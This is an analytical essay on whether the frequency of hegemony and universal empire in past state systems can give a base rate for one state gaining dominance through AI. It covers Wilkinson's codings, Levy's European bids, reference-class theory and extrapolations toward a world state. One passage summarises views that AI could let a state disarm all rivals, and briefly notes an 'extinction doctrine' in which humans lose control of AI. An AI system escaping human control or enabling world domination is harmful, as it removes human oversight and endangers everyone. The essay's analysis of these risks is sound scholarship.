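# How much past state systems can tell us about the chance of AI dominance by one state

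## What is being inferred from past state systems to AI dominance?

A state system is a group of states in which each must take the others' behaviour into account. The city-states of classical Greece formed one, as did the kingdoms of China's Warring States period. Some state systems kept several independent powers for centuries, while in others one state came to control or conquer the rest. Since the 2010s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that whoever gains a large enough lead in AI could do the same to the whole world. One way to get a first estimate of the chance of this is to count how often one state came to dominate past systems.

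The count depends on what "dominating" means. Scholars of international relations, who study how states deal with each other, have several terms for it with different meanings.

Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, one with three is tripolar, and one with more than three is multipolar. The Cold War system was bipolar because it had two great powers, the United States and the Soviet Union. Polarity describes only how strength is spread among states, not what the strongest state does with its strength.

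Hegemony is one state's effective control over the foreign policy of other states that keep their own governments. Rome's client kings, for example, kept their thrones but could not freely choose their wars and allies. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) takes this definition from the political scientist Michael Doyle. Under Doyle's definition, a state can control more or less of a system, whereas other scholars use the word for leadership of a whole system, which a state either has or lacks.

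A universal empire is one centralised state that rules most of a system's territory and people. The kingdom of Qin created one in 221 BCE, when it conquered the last of its rivals in China. Rome is the standard example, although it never ruled neighbours such as the Picts in Scotland, the larger German tribes and the Parthian Empire.

Balancing means forming alliances or building up strength to stop one state from dominating the system, as the European coalitions against Napoleon did. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it has this purpose. They therefore exclude a state that joins the rising power to beat a local rival, even if it calls the alliance defensive, but include a state without allies that copies the leader's weapons and institutions to hold its own against that leader.

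### The inference in steps

AI dominance is hegemony or universal empire over all other major powers, gained through superiority in AI. The inference from past systems to AI dominance runs as follows:

1. In past state systems, one state came to dominate the others with a certain frequency.
2. The present world, with the United States, China and the other major powers, is one more state system.
3. So that frequency is a starting estimate of the chance of AI dominance.

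Statisticians call such a frequency a base rate. It is how often an outcome occurred in a class of past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. They then raise or lower the estimate to account for how the new case differs from the past ones.

Historical frequencies count dominance by any means, while the conclusion is about dominance through AI. Qin and Rome, for example, won their empires with infantry and administrators. The probability of AI dominance is therefore a product of two factors, P(AI dominance) = P(dominance) × P(through AI, given dominance). The record of past state systems is evidence about the first factor but not the second. A forecaster who leaves out the second factor implicitly sets it to one, which assumes that any dominance would come through AI.

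The other gap between past state systems and AI dominance is the length of time considered. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all state systems fell under one state within 500 years, and that the risk was the same in every decade. The chance of getting through one decade without dominance would then be 0.5 to the power 1/50, or about 98.6%, which leaves a 1.4% chance of dominance per decade. People who worry about AI dominance mostly have the next decade or two in mind, so the 1.4% figure would be the relevant one for them.

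### Which past cases?

A base rate also needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which it is calculated. An insurer pricing a policy for a 22-year-old woman with a small car in a quiet town might find that in a year 12 in 100 drivers of her age make a claim, 6 in 100 owners of that car, and 4 in 100 drivers in that town. She belongs to all three classes, and each figure is correct. The insurer could look only at 22-year-olds who drive that car in that town, but there may be only three of them, too few to give a reliable rate. This is called the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the right one.

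State systems have the same problem, which partly explains why two of the best-known scholars of international relations could cite history to support opposite conclusions.

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is a central statement of balance-of-power theory, wrote in 1993 that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Kaufman and colleagues quote the line as the boldest form of the theory. Waltz argued that weaker states arm or find allies because they cannot know what an unchecked power will do next, however mildly it behaves today. Meanwhile, the dominant power wears itself down by taking on too many tasks abroad. For both reasons, Waltz judged in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a unipolar system is the least durable kind. He acknowledged that the theory cannot be used to predict when a lost balance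 will return, and that a dominant power may suppress balancing for a time, as he thought the United States had done in Europe.

Robert Gilpin, another realist, drew the opposite conclusion from the historical record. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he wrote that the recurrent pattern in every known civilisation was "for one state to unify the system under its imperial domination". Gilpin thought that states expand for as long as expansion is profitable, and that for most of history it was very profitable. Kaufman and colleagues list his reasons. Better transport and weapons made distant land cheaper to seize and hold. A large state could provide security at a lower cost, and it no longer paid tolls to neighbours it had absorbed. Most importantly, wealth in a farming society came from land, so a larger state was, other things being equal, also richer and stronger.

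Waltz and Gilpin drew on different cases. To illustrate how other states react to a bid for dominance, Waltz names Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, who all ruled in Europe between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. Gilpin's cycle of empires comes from the earlier agrarian world. A forecaster who starts from Waltz's cases will begin with a low chance of dominance, while one who starts from Gilpin's ancient empires will begin with a high one. Kaufman and colleagues agree with Gilpin about the older systems, having found in eight studies of premodern and non-European politics that hegemony was the usual outcome. But Gilpin held that the nation-state, sustained economic growth and a world market had since broken the cycle, which is reason not to apply the ancient pattern directly to the present.

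Gilpin and Waltz were also answering slightly different questions. Gilpin's sentence is about whether one state comes to dominate, while Waltz's is about what happens afterwards, so a single system can support both claims. For example, Qin unified China and collapsed within fifteen years, though the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the empire. Anyone forecasting AI dominance has to say whether a few years of dominance would count.

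### The claim about AI

Most of the AI writers in question have permanent dominance in mind. Their usual term is "decisive strategic advantage", which the blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of it as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to make "complete world domination" possible. The holder could be an AI system, a company or a state, but only the state version has an obvious counterpart in the history of state systems.

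In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, will gain such an advantage. The four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they do not share this belief. However, they document it closely from its proponents' own words.

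The argument begins with AI systems that can do AI research. Whoever has the best system improves fastest, so a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to spread this view, thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The leader then uses its AI to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences built by the thousand in robot factories, and coordinated drone swarms. Eventually it can disarm every rival with little damage to itself. It shuts down their AI programmes by threat or force, leaving nobody able to catch up.

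All this assumes the state keeps control of the system it builds. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect much the same pace of progress but think humans will lose control. They also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over human work without any one actor prevailing over all the others.

There are also more specific doubts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, calls it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, says the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if advanced AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. pimpale makes a similar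 point about the speed of AI development itself. If reaching superintelligence takes months or years instead of days, several projects may be approaching it at once, with none far ahead.

People in this debate usually use history as analogy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, compared a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs. That comparison uses one case, picked because it resembles what the writers expect. A base rate is a useful check on the analogy mainly because it has to include the leading states that tried for dominance and failed.

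### Three outcomes that a forecast must keep apart

"Dominance" can mean being the strongest state in a system, controlling the foreign policy of the other states, or ruling them. These outcomes occur with different frequencies.

Rome went from being plainly stronger than Macedon to governing it in about fifty years. After Rome defeated Macedon in 197 BCE, King Philip V kept his throne, but he gave up most of his fleet and his garrisons in Greece, and he helped Rome in its next war, against the Seleucid king Antiochus III. After two more wars with Macedon, Rome made it a province under a Roman governor in the 140s BCE.

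A state can also stop at any point between being the strongest and governing the others. In 2000 Waltz described the United States as the sole remaining great power. It was the strongest state everywhere and had near-hegemony in Western Europe, where governments largely followed its lead on defence. It had no such control over China, and it governed neither. A historian who counts every period in which one state was far ahead would include the United States of 2000 as a case of dominance. A forecaster who used that count as a base rate for world domination would start with much too high an estimate. But counting only universal empires would leave out the systems in which a state gave orders to its neighbours without annexing them.

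Writers on AI also differ in what they mean by dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", meaning from a world with no authority above the states to one in which some states answer to another. That covers both hegemony and empire. Amadori and colleagues speak of "military and economic dominance over the rest of the world", which could mean either, or perhaps only an enormous lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the holder of the advantage must be able to get its way by every lever of power indefinitely. The definition pimpale uses is less demanding. A state qualifies if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing, and if it could plausibly find the political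 will to do so. Such a state might ban advanced AI abroad but otherwise let other governments choose their own allies and trading partners. It would have great power over them, but not hegemony as Doyle defined it, and it has no clear place in a count of past empires.

Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it, as pimpale notes. Historical counts record only what states did, so a state that could have conquered its rivals but held back is counted as a case without dominance. The frequency of past empires therefore doesn't measure how often a state could have built one.

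## How often did one state dominate in the historical records?

In most of the ancient and non-European state systems that scholars have examined on this question, one state eventually dominated the others. In modern Europe, every attempt at dominance failed. In long series of dated observations for the ancient Near East and East Asia, one state was often the strongest but much less often in control. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some scholars counted whole systems, others counted the condition of a system on particular dates, and others counted the attempts of single states.

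### Counting state systems

To test balance-of-power theory, Kaufman and colleagues counted state systems but excluded modern Europe, because scholars had built the theory on European evidence. More of that evidence could show whether the theory was right about Europe, but not whether it held elsewhere. The present system couldn't settle the question either, since nobody could know in 2007 whether other states would eventually balance against the United States.

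The eight case studies fall between 900 BCE and 1900 CE and cover seven systems, because two are about the rise of Rome. In the Middle East, Assyria conquered Babylonia and, for a time, Egypt in the seventh century BCE, but collapsed before the century ended. In India, the Maurya dynasty ruled most of the subcontinent by 232 BCE, when that study ends. Qin conquered China, and Rome conquered the Mediterranean. In Mexico, the Aztecs took tribute from many of their neighbours until Spain overthrew them in 1521. In East Asia between 1300 and 1900, China was usually the leading state, and Korea and Vietnam accepted a lower rank under the Ming dynasty.

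Greece in the fifth century BCE is the clearest exception. Persia was far larger than any Greek city, but its invasion failed. Richard Little, who wrote that study, thinks the sea and straits between Persia and Greece were an important barrier.

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that in their cases "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They thought this was almost enough by itself to refute balance-of-power theory, but they also examined whether states had tried to balance and failed because they were too weak.

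"Hegemony" in that sentence covers very different degrees of control. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. This definition can cover both Qin, which abolished the kingdoms it conquered, and the Ming emperors, who took tribute from Korea's kings but left them on the throne. The finding therefore doesn't show how often universal empires formed.

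A count of systems also doesn't show how long dominance took. China's independent states fought one another for about five centuries before Qin won, but that whole period counts as a single case of domination. A forecaster in 500 BCE who said that no state would unify China in the next two hundred years would have been right.

### Counting dates

Counting by units of time avoids this problem. Kaufman and colleagues count by decade in their conclusion. The political scientist Wilkinson set out a count date by date in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, so anyone can redo it under a different definition.

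Wilkinson used histories of a system to classify its condition in one year out of every ten, choosing from seven categories. Empire means a universal empire. In a hegemony, one state claims supremacy and the others, especially former great powers, act accordingly by paying tribute or following its lead. In a unipolar system, one state claims supremacy and extends its influence much further than any other, but many states resist or ignore it. All three conditions involve one great power, but Wilkinson uses "unipolar" only when that state doesn't control the rest. The other categories are bipolar, tripolar, multipolar and nonpolar (many small states and no great power).

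The "Central" system of the title formed in the Near East around 1500 BCE, when the Egyptian and Mesopotamian systems merged. Its main powers over the next eight centuries were Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the Hittite kingdom of Hatti. Mitanni, Elam and Urartu were strong for shorter periods. An earlier article, Wilkinson (1999), *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC–AD 1850*, uses the same seven values to code East Asia at 25-year intervals. At its largest, the East Asian system included China, Korea, Mongolia, Tibet and much of Southeast Asia.

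| Condition | Near East, 1500–700 BCE (81 dates) | Far East, 1025 BCE–1850 CE (116 dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Empire | 0 (0%) | 12 (10.3%) |
| Hegemony | 3 (3.7%) | 11 (9.5%) |
| Unipolar, without hegemony | 21 (25.9%) | 34 (29.3%) |
| Bipolar | 6 (7.4%) | 14 (12.1%) |
| Tripolar | 15 (18.5%) | 11 (9.5%) |
| Multipolar | 36 (44.4%) | 32 (27.6%) |
| Nonpolar | 0 (0%) | 2 (1.7%) |

No condition accounts for a majority of dates in either system. Wilkinson reads the Near Eastern figures as weak support for the idea that multipolarity is normal. The Far Eastern figures do not support that idea, because a single leading state without control over the others was slightly more common than multipolarity. Wilkinson had similarly found that neither multipolarity nor hegemony nor empire was normal in India from the sixth century BCE to 1800.

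### What the definition does to the count

The base rate of dominance by one state depends on how dominance is defined. In the Near Eastern series, one state was at least far ahead of the others on 24 of 81 dates (29.6%), reached hegemony or empire on 3.7%, and reached empire on none. The same figures for the Far Eastern series are 49.1%, 19.8% and 10.3%. AI dominance means hegemony or empire, so the corresponding base rates are 3.7% and 19.8%.

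The Near Eastern record is coded as hegemonic three times, all during one episode. Egypt under Amenhotep III rose to supremacy between 1390 and 1380 BCE, and other states mostly submitted to it or joined it, which scholars call bandwagoning. Egypt had lost its supremacy by 1350, after it began to turn inward.

The count for empire is zero partly because Wilkinson's series stops at 700 BCE, just before Assyria's greatest conquests. Wilkinson calls this end point arbitrary. The Assyrian case study in the book by Kaufman and colleagues runs from 900 to 600 BCE, so it includes the sack of Babylon in 689 and the invasion of Egypt in 671. For the two centuries that both works cover, Wilkinson codes Assyria as the single leading power on 10 of 21 dates and never as a hegemon. Most of the apparent disagreement about Assyria therefore comes from which centuries each work includes.

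The starting date affects the result for the Far East. Eight of the eleven dates coded as hegemony there come from the first two centuries, when the Zhou dynasty presided over a small system in the Yellow River basin. Wilkinson warns that the dynasty's chronology is very unsettled before 841 BCE. If the series began in 825 BCE, the share of dates with hegemony or empire would drop from 19.8% to 13.9%.

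Snapshots can also miss an event altogether. Qin's short-lived empire fell between two of them. Wilkinson codes the system as hegemonic in 225 BCE and bipolar in 200 BCE, so the first unification of China, probably the most cited universal empire outside Rome, contributes nothing to the twelve codings of empire. (They fall under later dynasties, the Han, Tang, Mongol and Manchu.)

The coding also depends on how far the system extends. In 1500 the Ming dynasty ruled all of China, and a historian who treated China as the whole system would call that an empire. Wilkinson codes the system as unipolar because Siam was independent, Burma was divided among several states, and the Mongols were raiding across the northern frontier. By 1850 the Manchu rulers were weaker than they had been for a long time and faced the Taiping Rebellion. The coding still rises from unipolar to hegemonic that year, because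 the European powers' system had absorbed parts of Southeast Asia and the Manchu looked more dominant over what remained.

### From a share of dates to a chance of change

These percentages are shares of time, but the codings also allow a rough estimate of how likely a system without a dominant state is to gain one within a given period.

In the Near East, one of the 77 ten-year intervals that began without hegemony or empire ended with one or the other, a rate of 1.3% per decade. In the Far East, 11 of 93 such 25-year intervals did, or about 12% per interval and 5% per decade. Several of those 11 were the Han dynasty recovering a position it had recently lost, so the cases are far from independent.

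The starting condition made a large difference in the Far East. One state was already well ahead at the start of ten of those eleven intervals. Of the 59 intervals that began with no single leading state, only one, from 725 to 750 CE, ended in hegemony or empire. The system may have passed briefly through unipolarity during that interval. Someone who sees the present world as bipolar, with the United States and China as its two great powers, would have reason to start with an estimate closer to 1 in 59 than to 11 in 93.

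### Why the leading states of the Near East fell back

Wilkinson looked for cases in which Near Eastern rivals joined forces in time to stop a rising state and found almost none, so the low share of hegemony there should not be taken as a sign of such alliances. The system went from multipolarity to having one state on top seven times. In some of these cases the other powers sided with the rising state, and in others they fought it one at a time and refused to help each other, which is how Assyria prevailed under Tiglath-pileser I and again under Ashurnasirpal II.

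Some coalitions did form. Thutmose III of Egypt beat one at Megiddo in the fifteenth century BCE. South Syrian states resisted Shalmaneser III of Assyria together in the 840s BCE, until their alliance dissolved and he defeated Damascus, which was fighting alone. In 720 BCE a group of rebels and neighbours moved promptly against Sargon II but lost at Qarqar. In Wilkinson's summary, coalitions formed "often late, and always failed".

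The leading states lost power mostly because of their own internal politics. Civil war ended Assyria's predominance in the eleventh century BCE and again after 827. Its predominance weakened once more in the 720s, when rebels deposed Shalmaneser V and Babylon revolted. Internal rebellions weakened Hatti, and Egypt's kings twice gave up foreign commitments to focus on domestic affairs.

Wilkinson suggests that a Roman or Chinese imperial historian would have blamed the near-absence of hegemony in this period on the conquerors' poor technique. They ruled through tribute and personal submission instead of a permanent bureaucracy, and subject peoples revolted at the first opportunity. If that explanation is right, the near-absence of hegemony is mainly evidence of how hard it was to hold large conquests together, and the 3.7% is a poor measure of how well balancing works.

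### Counting bids for dominance in Europe

The usual evidence that balancing works comes from modern Europe, where each case is one state's attempt to dominate the continent. Following the historian Ludwig Dehio, Levy (1985), in *Theories of General War*, lists six attempts. Five were by the rulers Waltz named, from Charles V to Hitler, and the other was by Philip II of Spain, a Habsburg like Charles. Each attempt led to a major war involving nearly all the great powers, and each failed.

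Levy reports Dehio's view that the core states of Europe avoided hegemony only because a power from outside the core intervened, first the Ottoman Empire, then Britain, then the United States. Scholars use the term "marchland power" for a state on the edge of a system that can enter it and restore the balance. Kaufman and colleagues, who also draw on Dehio, name Russia and the United States as the main examples.

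The European figure of none out of six is a success rate per attempt, so it can't be compared directly with a share of dates or a share of systems. Under the method of the eight case studies, modern Europe would count as one system that stayed independent. The closest Near Eastern equivalent to a count of attempts is the seven rises from multipolarity, of which one reached hegemony and none reached empire. The match is still poor, because one state had become the clear leader in all seven, whereas the European list also includes challengers who never did.

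The count of six is also slightly uncertain. Levy points out that historians who write about a Habsburg bid do not always mean the same wars. By 1635 at the latest, the Thirty Years' War was mainly a struggle over the European balance of power, and counting it separately would raise the total to seven, still with no successes.

A more serious doubt is about what counts as failure. In 1810 Napoleon's relatives and allies held thrones from Spain to Naples, and in 1941 Hitler controlled or was allied with most of the continent west of the Soviet Union. Someone applying Wilkinson's rules to Europe at those dates would have had to seriously consider coding it as a hegemony. Both are failures in Levy's list because they were defeated within a few years. Qin's empire was also brief, but scholars treat it as a success. Some of that difference is justified, because Qin had conquered all its major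 rivals, while Napoleon and Hitler never subdued Britain or Russia. But a forecaster who would count five years of world domination through AI as dominance should not count Napoleon as a complete failure.

Scholars who define hegemony by economic strength reach a different count for the same centuries. Immanuel Wallerstein, who studied the history of the capitalist world economy, counted the Dutch in the seventeenth century, Britain in the nineteenth and the United States in the twentieth as hegemons. Levy contrasts this with Albert Bergesen, who also required political and military strength and so excluded the Dutch. Modern history therefore had zero, two or three hegemons, depending on the definition. None of the economic hegemons controlled the foreign policy of all the other great powers, so none would count as dominant in the sense that matters for AI.

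Other states treated the leading sea powers differently from the conquerors on Levy's list. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared how often states allied against the leading power in Europe and against the leading sea power in the world over the past five centuries. States often formed coalitions against a would-be hegemon in Europe, but did so much less often at sea. When power at sea was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

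Levy and Thompson attribute this to the different aims of land and sea powers. A strong land power threatened to take its neighbours' territory, while sea powers cared more about access to markets. They conclude that balance-of-power theory holds for Europe, and perhaps for some other continental systems, but that there is no general law that states form coalitions against whichever state is strongest. On their reading, it is unsurprising that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

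Rivals still sometimes fought a sea power. In the first of Louis XIV's three major wars, England sided with France against the Dutch, whose ships and trade it saw as the greater problem. By the second war, France had become such a threat on land that Levy finds nearly all the European great powers, including England, allied against it.

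## Which class of past cases should the estimate come from?

The historical records give very different chances of dominance for the ancient Near East, the Far East and modern Europe. The present world has something in common with each of these systems, so a forecaster could start from any of them, and the choice would change the forecast severalfold.

### The narrowest class with enough cases

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) and traced it to the fact that any single event has indefinitely many properties.

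Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed in 1949 that we use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule with one correction, that a class should be narrowed only by features that affect the outcome. Someone valuing a house should compare it with houses that have the same number of bathrooms, but need not match the street number.

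The rule works well for house prices because there are many houses. For AI dominance, the narrowest relevant class would be global systems of nuclear-armed states in which one state leads in advanced AI. The present world is its only member, and nobody knows how it will turn out. Without the AI lead, the class still has one member, the system that has existed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Dropping nuclear weapons as well extends that system back some decades but doesn't add a second one. The class gains members only when the forecaster also drops the requirement that the system be global, and those new members lack all three of the features that most plausibly matter. No class of state systems is both narrow enough to resemble the present and large enough to give reliable statistics.

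Falling back on several wider classes raises another difficulty, because their rates may conflict. Franklin gives an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker. Suppose that 99% of Texans are millionaires but only 1% of philosophers are, and we want to know the chance that Jones, a Texan philosopher, is a millionaire. There are no figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. If the two rates were similar, it would hardly matter which we used, but when they conflict this badly, any way of combining them is unreliable.

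Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, has since proposed a way to handle such cases when accurate frequencies are available for both wider classes but not for their overlap. A forecaster of AI dominance is worse off, because even the frequencies for the wider classes change with the starting date and the definition of hegemony.

### Treating probability as a degree of belief

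The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that forecasters who treat a probability as a degree of belief still face the problem of which class of cases to use, and that most other interpretations of probability have their own version of it.

In the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce the outcome, and one can describe the set-up behind any event in many ways.

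If people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief want those beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which ones. They can avoid that choice by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, but then a 1% chance of AI dominance is as acceptable as a 60% chance. Hájek calls accounts that require only consistency "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on such a number.

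Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The chance of dominance given a state system and the chance given a nuclear-armed state system are then separate quantities, which can differ without contradiction. Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which one to rely on.

### What statistical methods can add

Computer scientists have found that the problem gets easier for people who make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will need to return, and both have passed every test so far, yet they often disagree. In 2023 Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein proved that the hospital need not choose between them arbitrarily:

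1. It picks out the patients for whom one model's prediction is higher than the other's by more than some margin, say five percentage points.
2. It checks how many of those patients actually returned. The two models' average predictions for the group are more than five points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than two and a half points.
3. It corrects that model, which lowers the model's average squared error.
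4. It repeats the process. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must come to an end, and at that point the models agree on nearly all patients.

The hospital would need roughly 34,000 patient records for two reasonably good models to agree to within five points on 95% of patients. It can use their disagreement to decide where to look for evidence.

A single prediction has no comparable group of cases to check it against. If one forecaster gives AI dominance a 2% chance and another 40%, nobody can collect thousands of similar worlds and count how many end in dominance. The two forecasters could test their methods on the past, but Wilkinson's two series together have fewer than 200 dates, and no state had nuclear weapons or AI at any of them.

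A proposal from legal scholarship needs less data. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) considers a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her risk without the spill look low. The defendant's lawyer points out that she smokes. If the jury used everything it knew about her, it would have a class of one person and could infer nothing.

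Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same task as choosing a statistical model. A student who draws a very wiggly curve through a few data points will fit those points closely and predict new ones badly, because the curve follows random noise. A class that is too narrow has the same fault, while one that is too broad ignores real differences. Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two. One that Cheng recommends is the Akaike information criterion,

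AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. The model with the lower score is better, and every extra quantity costs two points.

Wilkinson's Far Eastern dates are enough for a small trial. The simple model puts all 93 intervals that began without a dominant state in one class, with a rate of 11/93. The other model separates the 34 that began with one state far ahead, where the rate is 10/34, from the remaining 59, where it is 1/59. The simple model scores 69.6 and the split model 55.3. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as strong evidence, so a forecaster should keep the two kinds of interval apart. (The formula assumes that the intervals are independent. They are not, so the real margin is probably smaller.)

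The same test can't be run for nuclear weapons. Splitting the intervals into those with nuclear weapons and those without would put all 93 in one group, so the score couldn't show whether nuclear weapons matter. Franklin says that a feature's relevance can come either from a correlation in the data or from prior knowledge. Where the data can't establish a correlation, Franklin would have experts or a cross-examiner scrutinise the prior knowledge. For AI dominance, this means we have to rely on arguments about deterrence and technology where we would otherwise use statistics.

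Cheng limits the proposal to the courtroom for a related reason. Nobody knows how to find the single best model, but a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better. Forecasters can use the method in the same limited way, to reject some classes in favour of others.

### Candidate classes for AI dominance

The table below lists the main classes a forecaster might use. The last column converts each record into a chance of dominance within 20 years.

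| Class | Unit | Time horizon | Record | Implied chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near East, 1500–700 BCE | Interval that began without a dominant state | 10 years | 1 of 77 | 2.6% |
| Far East, 1025 BCE–1850 CE | Interval that began without a dominant state | 25 years | 11 of 93 | 10% |
| Far East, one state already far ahead | Interval, as above | 25 years | 10 of 34 | 24% |
| Far East, no single leading state | Interval, as above | 25 years | 1 of 59 | 1.4% |
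| Premodern and non-European systems | Whole system | Several centuries | Most of 7 | 7.5%, if 6 of the 7 fell within 500 years |
| Modern Europe | Bid for hegemony | Length of the bid | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Global system since about 1850 | Decade | 10 years | 0 of 17 | 0% |
| Long-run political unification | The whole world | 1,700 to 3,000 years | Projected dates from AD 3700 to 5000 | Close to 0% |

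The raw records can't be compared because they use different units. The Far Eastern rate of 11 in 93 looks nine times as high as the Near Eastern rate of 1 in 77, but it covers 25 years and the other covers ten. If the chance of dominance is p in a period of u years, and the risk stays the same throughout, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(T/u).

With this formula, the Far Eastern rate is only about four times the Near Eastern one.

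Converting a rate per system into a chance for the next 20 years requires knowing how long systems last. Kaufman and colleagues found hegemony in most of their seven systems, but using that share as the 20-year chance would overstate it by a factor of ten or more. The 7.5% in the table assumes that each system lasted as long as China's five centuries of war before Qin won. A longer period would lower it.

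Converting a rate per bid into a chance over time requires an estimate of how often states make bids. There were six between 1519, when Charles V became emperor, and 1945, or about one every 70 years. All six failed, so the observed rate is zero both per bid and per year, though six failures can't show that success is impossible. If one had succeeded, the rate would be 17% per bid but only about 5% per 20 years. The rate per bid is the relevant one if the race to superintelligence is already an attempt at world dominance. If no government is attempting this yet, the estimate should also allow for the chance that none will.

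I would put more weight on the Far Eastern intervals than on the other classes. They measure the right outcome, they convert easily to a 20-year forecast, and there are more of them. But the resulting estimate depends mostly on whether the United States is far ahead of China today or is one of two great powers.

### Extrapolating the growth of states

The last row of the table treats the world as one long trend instead of a set of separate systems. In the 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that there were about half a million independent political units in 1500 BCE, most of them villages, and 193 at the time of the lecture. If the number kept falling at the average rate between those two dates, halving about every 310 years, one state would be left in about AD 4350. In an interview published with the lecture, Carneiro thought a world state would take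 "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

Carneiro attributes the trend to war in places that the losers can't leave. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move and farm elsewhere. In the valleys of coastal Peru, which lie between desert, mountains and sea, a defeated village had to stay and submit, so villages merged into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states. On this theory the whole planet resembles a Peruvian valley, since a defeated state has nowhere to go. This is a reason to expect unification eventually, but it doesn't tell us when.

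Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, found that political integration had grown along a quadratic curve in 289 archaeological cases covering 12,000 years. Extrapolating this trend, they concluded that a world state is likely to appear by AD 5000.

In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) used an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. The usual formula is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of land or population. If one state had 70% of the world's land and three others had 10% each, the effective number would be 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9. This number has fallen exponentially over 5,000 years. The trend reaches a single state around the year 3700 for land and around 5000 for population. A combined estimate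 that also uses the size of the largest state gives 4600.

The result depends heavily on which trend one picks. The forum post *One World Government by 2150* extrapolates the size of the largest election ever held, which has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries. India set the current record in 2024, with 642 million voters. If the trend continues, the record will pass the likely world population in the middle of the next century. All these curves fit the past reasonably well, but their end dates are almost 3,000 years apart.

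There are other reasons to give this class little weight. A world state could be a voluntary federation in which no state dominates the others, although Carneiro doubted that societies ever give up sovereignty willingly. The trend can also reverse for long periods. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonies became independent. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a long series of ever larger leading states but finds no existing state big enough to replace the United States in that role. Taagepera and Nemčok also warn that "projections are not predictions". The number and size of states have often changed completely within a hundred years, so they consider the immediate future unpredictable even if the trend continues. People who worry about AI dominance fear that kind of sudden departure from the trend.

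### Should a forecaster use base rates at all?

Some critics think no class of past cases can support a probability estimate for events like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about human extinction caused by AI, which they call "an event like no other". They acknowledge that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like past cases than even geopolitical events are.

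Dominance by one state is less extreme than human extinction and, unlike extinction, has past cases to count, because states have dominated other states many times. But part of the objection still applies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, which is one of the main uncertainties. Qin and Rome don't provide any either, and can at most inform an estimate of how states respond to a rival with a large lead.

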